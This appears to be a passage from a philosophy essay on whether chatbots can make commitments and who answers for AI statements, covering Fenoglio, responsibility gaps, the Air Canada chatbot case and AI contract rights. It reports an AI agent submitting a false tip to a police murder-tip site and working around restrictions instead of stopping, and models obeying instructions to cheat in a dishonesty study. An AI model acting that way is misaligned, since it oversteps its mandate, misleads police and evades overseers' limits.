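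In *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), Fenoglio uses the same account to exclude language models. He argues that in an exchange with a language model the human does all the scorekeeping, and he gives three conditions that make the exchange one-sided: only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans bear commitments and are accountable for them, and the model's output has practical standing only if humans take it up. He holds that a more capable model would not change this, because to undertake a commitment, a speaker must occupy a place in a practice where others can challenge it, impose sanctions on it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it bears the consequences.

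Fenoglio's first condition looks doubtful. The shop's chatbot may well tell the customer that the warehouse received only one boot, and hold her to her earlier statement that she had posted both. That is at least a good imitation of keeping score. Fenoglio would class it as a causal process whose results count only once a person assesses them, but his argument then depends mostly on the second condition, that only humans are accountable. That condition accurately describes how shops and their customers now deal with chatbots, but Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make artificial systems accountable too. He rules out only that a machine could become accountable through its own improvement. His account therefore strongly supports Winograd and Flores's argument as applied to today's chatbots, but not the claim that computers can never make commitments.

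None of these writers discusses the refund, but their accounts imply different verdicts on it:

| Account | Who promised? | If no refund comes |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd and Flores | The shop, if anyone | The shop broke its word |
| McCarthy | The program, on the shop's behalf | The program is incorrect and the shop owes the money |
| Green and Michel | The shop, if the date fell within its commitments | The shop broke its word |
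| Löhr | The chatbot, as its users must see it | The chatbot is responsible, in a broadened sense |
| Fenoglio | Only the people who deployed or endorsed the chatbot | Those people are accountable |
| van Woudenberg and colleagues | Not the chatbot | The chatbot has broken nothing |

### Reliability and obligation

Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence could show that a machine has made a commitment. In the refund example, suppose the shop checks a thousand of its chatbot's refund messages against bank records and finds that 990 of the refunds arrived on time. The customer then has excellent grounds for expecting her money by Friday, but it does not follow that anybody owes it to her by then. A man who walks his dog past the same house at seven every morning is just as reliable, yet he wrongs nobody by staying in bed, even if someone in the house relies on him to wake up. Nor does unreliability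 show that no commitment was made, since a man who breaks half his promises has still made all of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the obligations created by promises are peculiar in that people take them on voluntarily and owe them only to those they have promised. A count of punctual refunds captures neither feature. It would also treat some late refunds as broken promises when they are not. If the customer says that next week will do, she has released the shop from the Friday deadline, and a refund on Tuesday breaks no promise.

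A better experiment would test for these features by having a model promise to cooperate in a game that rewards cheating, and comparing its choices with those it makes when it has promised nothing. It would also check whether the model treats the player it promised differently from a bystander, and whether it changes course when that player releases it from the promise. A model that passed these tests would have shown that it can follow the practice of promising, which is a real and useful ability. But the tests would not settle whether the model, or its operator, owed anything to a player the model let down.

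Behaviour matters indirectly. People would be foolish to give the standing of a promisor to a system that ignored what it had said the day before, and a long record of doing what it said it would do would be a reason to consider granting that standing. But someone would still have to grant it, much as a bank still has to decide whether to lend to a reliable customer.

### Companies

The shop in the example is probably a company. A company has no body and feels nothing, yet it makes binding promises every day. So if a responsible being has to be a creature that can suffer or feel ashamed, the second premise, that only a responsible being can enter into commitments, is false.

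Winograd and Flores need only the weaker reading of responsibility, on which a responsible being is one that others can hold to its commitments. Companies qualify because a customer can write to a shop, damage its reputation and claim money from it. Companies also lack bodies and emotions, which is a further reason not to rule machines out merely for lacking them.

The people behind a company do not literally carry its commitments, though a defender may answer that they do. The customer cannot normally demand her refund from the clerk who packed the boots, the manager who wrote the returns policy or a shareholder, and the shop would still owe her the money if all of them left. Similarly, the council's spokesperson is not personally bound by the council's commitment to the bus station.

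The commitment still depends on people. Someone at the shop has to decide what the shop will offer, read the customer's complaint, judge whether the complaint is fair, and have the power to put things right. Companies can make promises because people have set up rules about who may speak for a company, what it owns, and who deals with its failures. A language model does not gain that position just by writing what a company's staff would write.

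The comparison would count against Winograd and Flores if a company could keep making promises with nobody in it. If the shop's only owner died without heirs, its software might keep ordering boots, answering customers and paying refunds from the shop's account. Proposals to give AI systems their own contract rights make this a little less far-fetched. If a refund failed to arrive, a court might order payment from the account, so the customer could get her money back. The chatbot might even explain correctly that the bank had rejected the transfer. But if she thought this was a poor excuse, there would be nobody at the shop to persuade.

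## Who is responsible for what a system says or does

Winograd and Flores also had a practical reason to deny that computers make commitments. In a passage from their book, quoted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Terry Winograd*, they warn against "the dangerous mistake of interpreting the machine as making commitments", because it conceals "the source of responsibility". They regard the machine as an intermediary and attribute the commitment in its language to "those who produce the system".

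"Responsible" can mean several things. Suppose the pharmacist's order-filling machine gives a patient ten times the right dose because a sensor has failed. The sensor is causally responsible, though nobody would blame it. If a technician noticed the fault and ignored it, he is morally responsible, and people can fairly blame him. The head pharmacist is answerable, so the patient's family can ask her what happened and expect her to make amends, even if she was on holiday that week. The hospital is probably liable, which means it has a legal duty to pay, and some laws impose that duty even when nobody was careless.

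The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* starts from a similar list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which includes the capacity to understand what a norm requires, reason about it and act accordingly. A machine might acquire much of that capacity and still owe the family nothing. The entry also cites Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, who advises keeping accountability separate from liability because an insurer can pay a claim without anyone finding out what went wrong.

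Winograd and Flores's warning about concealing the source of responsibility assumes that there is one. But a machine's not being responsible doesn't imply that some person is. When lightning burns down a barn, the lightning isn't responsible, and there may be nobody else to blame. Winograd and Flores therefore need a further premise, that whenever a computer says or does something, some person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. This was fairly plausible for SHRDLU, because Winograd had written its rules, but it is less plausible for programs that learn.

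### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create such gaps. According to the summary of his argument in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* (Sætra, 2021), even the makers of these machines cannot predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to hold either makers or operators responsible for it.

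In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains how a bank that lets software decide on loans could leave nobody morally responsible for the decisions. On the usual view, a person is morally responsible for something only if she controlled the action that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. If the software decides without anyone's approval, nobody controls the decision. If even specialists cannot predict what it will decide, nobody is in a position to know. And because large teams build and run the system, each person's contribution may be too small to justify much blame.

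Sætra thinks the gap is an illusion. The builders of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not foresee its moves. Sætra replies that a being with greater mental powers could have, so the moves were unpredictable only in practice. This does not help much, because the knowledge condition concerns what the engineers themselves could have known. Sætra's other reply, that unpredictability would not matter anyway, is better. A man who lets off a firework in a crowded square knows that he cannot tell whom it will hit, and we blame him for lighting it.

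Many companies that release unpredictable systems are in a similar position. *Influential Machines*, a book on the rhetoric of computing, describes a hypothetical designer who makes two chatbots that learn from their users.

A designer could make the same decisions about two chatbots, and one might become a help to people with depression while the other picks up racism from trolls. The book calls this moral luck. But Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after two days of racist and sexist tweets, and a designer who repeats the experiment now can hardly blame bad luck. As people learn how systems fail, they have fewer excuses for not foreseeing such failures.

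Other replies accept that there may be nobody to blame, and ask who should deal with the harm. Goetze compares developers and users to the parents of a child who breaks a neighbour's window. The parents may have done nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Nissenbaum proposed making software developers strictly liable, as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be, so that they would pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Sætra adds that if unpredictability were an excuse, companies could profit from making their systems less predictable, and would expose other people to more risk.

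These are good reasons to make somebody answer and pay, but they do not show that anybody did wrong. So a gap in blame may be real in some cases, but people can close a gap in answerability or liability by deciding who has to answer and who has to pay. Winograd and Flores are right that someone should answer and pay, but this does not follow from the fact that a computer cannot.

### Air Canada's chatbot

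Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel.

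Moffatt bought tickets there and back at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline did not give the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

According to the tribunal member, Rivers (2024), Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. If the tribunal had accepted this argument, it would also have excused the airline for whatever its telephone staff told callers. Rivers characterised the airline's position more narrowly: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". People often retell the case that way, as one in which an airline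 claimed that its chatbot was a legal person.

Rivers called the suggestion "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of its site against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

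So the statement was Air Canada's, and Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything. His ruling is also relevant to the invented refund date in the boots example, because the airline was liable for a statement that contradicted its own policy. But he found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than holding it to a promise. Moffatt therefore had to show that he reasonably relied on a careless statement and lost money by it, whereas someone who receives a promise can complain when it is broken even if she never relied on it.

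Air Canada paid. It did not explain why it thought it was not liable, or tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Nobody established why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The case may not have involved a learning system, so we can learn little from it about Matthias's gap. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman describes the case as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

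### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The form falsely indicated that the sender might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

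It is hard to say who told the police anything when Claude sent them the tip about the murder. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions, so it made sense to treat the chatbot's answers as the airline's. Anthropic had not asked Claude to speak to the police on its behalf and had no view about the murder. If a neighbour had sent the tip, a detective could have rung her and asked how she knew. Nobody owed the detective an answer about Claude's tip, because no person had claimed to know anything.

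The police could still reasonably ask Anthropic why it had let a model act on live websites, and why they had to wait until October to hear about it. Anthropic partly answered in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and that it was changing Claude's training.

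Many sentences in Anthropic's report have Claude as their subject, including one in which it submits a form "when it should not have". Winograd and Flores might see this as the mistake they described, and the software ethicist Don Gotterbarn has objected to the phrase "computer error" on similar grounds, because it discourages programmers from seeing errors as their own. But Anthropic published the report under its own name, notified the agencies involved and said what it would change, so describing Claude as the one that acted did not hide which company was responsible.

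Responsibility was hidden in a simpler way, because nothing about the tip led the police to Anthropic. They had nobody to question until the company came forward. A rule requiring agents to identify their operators when they submit a form would help, whatever one thinks about machine commitments.

### Cheating through a machine

Experiments on cheating suggest how delegation affects people's sense of responsibility. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result ten times. They paid from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a six, so people could earn more by lying.

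In the first study, they divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported their own rolls, and the other three had a machine report for them. Of those three, one wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each number. Another chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The last turned a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

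About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent among those who wrote rules, 50 per cent among those who chose examples, and 15 per cent among those who used the dial. In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. A person who writes "if the die shows two, report six" must admit to herself that she is asking for one, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to lie without telling it to. This resembles the concealment that Winograd and Flores feared, except that people may also be hiding their responsibility from themselves. But the results do not show that anyone thought the machine had taken on a commitment. In a third study,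 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents. Vague instructions seem to matter more than beliefs about machines, and a manager can give an instruction like "get the numbers up" to a human employee just as easily.

The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and several language models. About half of the people told to cheat fully refused, although they had a financial incentive to comply, while the models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may behave differently. Still, a company that replaces an employee with a compliant machine loses the safeguard of someone who can refuse to lie and who has to answer for it if he goes along.

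*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) found that dishonest advice written by GPT-2, an early language model, made people lie more even when they knew its source, whereas honest advice had no effect. The paper suggests that people can use an AI adviser as a scapegoat. Onlookers may not accept the excuse, and *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) notes that little is known about how AI affects decisions to punish.

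### Machines with money of their own

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose, mainly for the sake of safety, that the law should let some AI systems hold property and make contracts. A capable system that can own things and trade has something to lose from conflict with people, so it has a reason to cooperate. Their proposal also bears on Winograd and Flores's argument, because a system with its own money could pay for the harm it did.

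The idea that machines might make contracts predates language models. *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, a law journal article, argues that computers able to rewrite their own instructions can at least appear to form intentions and give consent. Sætra suggests that the law could treat machines rather like limited liability companies if people found this useful.

To hold a system liable, a court would have to be able to identify it. If an agent breaks a contract and its operator then replaces the underlying model, the court must decide whether the new model owes the debt. The simplest solution is probably to attach the debt to a registered account, whichever model is running. The operator must also be unable to empty the account before the court can reach it. That would be enough to compensate a victim, but losing the money would sanction the system itself only if the loss mattered to the system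 or at least changed how it behaved.

An account that pays out when something goes wrong makes the system liable, but a deposit could do the same without a contract. Commitment in Winograd and Flores's sense also requires that the other party can hold the system to what it promised. A law that recognised an agent as a party to contracts would give it a legal status that present agents lack. But a company relies on its staff's judgement, and it is not clear that a court should accept an agent's own judgement in place of theirs.

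Critics object that contract rights for AI systems would shield companies. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person with $500 in its account and been solely liable for its statements. Moffatt could have won the case and still received over $300 less than the award, while the airline kept the fares. Lawmakers could require larger accounts or compulsory insurance. Better still, they could keep the company liable alongside its agent. The computer ethicist John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that one person's being responsible "does not entail that other persons are not also responsible". The case for contract rights therefore does not require releasing developers from responsibility.

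Recent proposals in the US Congress focus on AI developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Senate negotiators have a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither proposal is law. The Philadelphia tip caused the police little measurable financial loss, and prompt notice would probably have been more useful to them than a right to sue.
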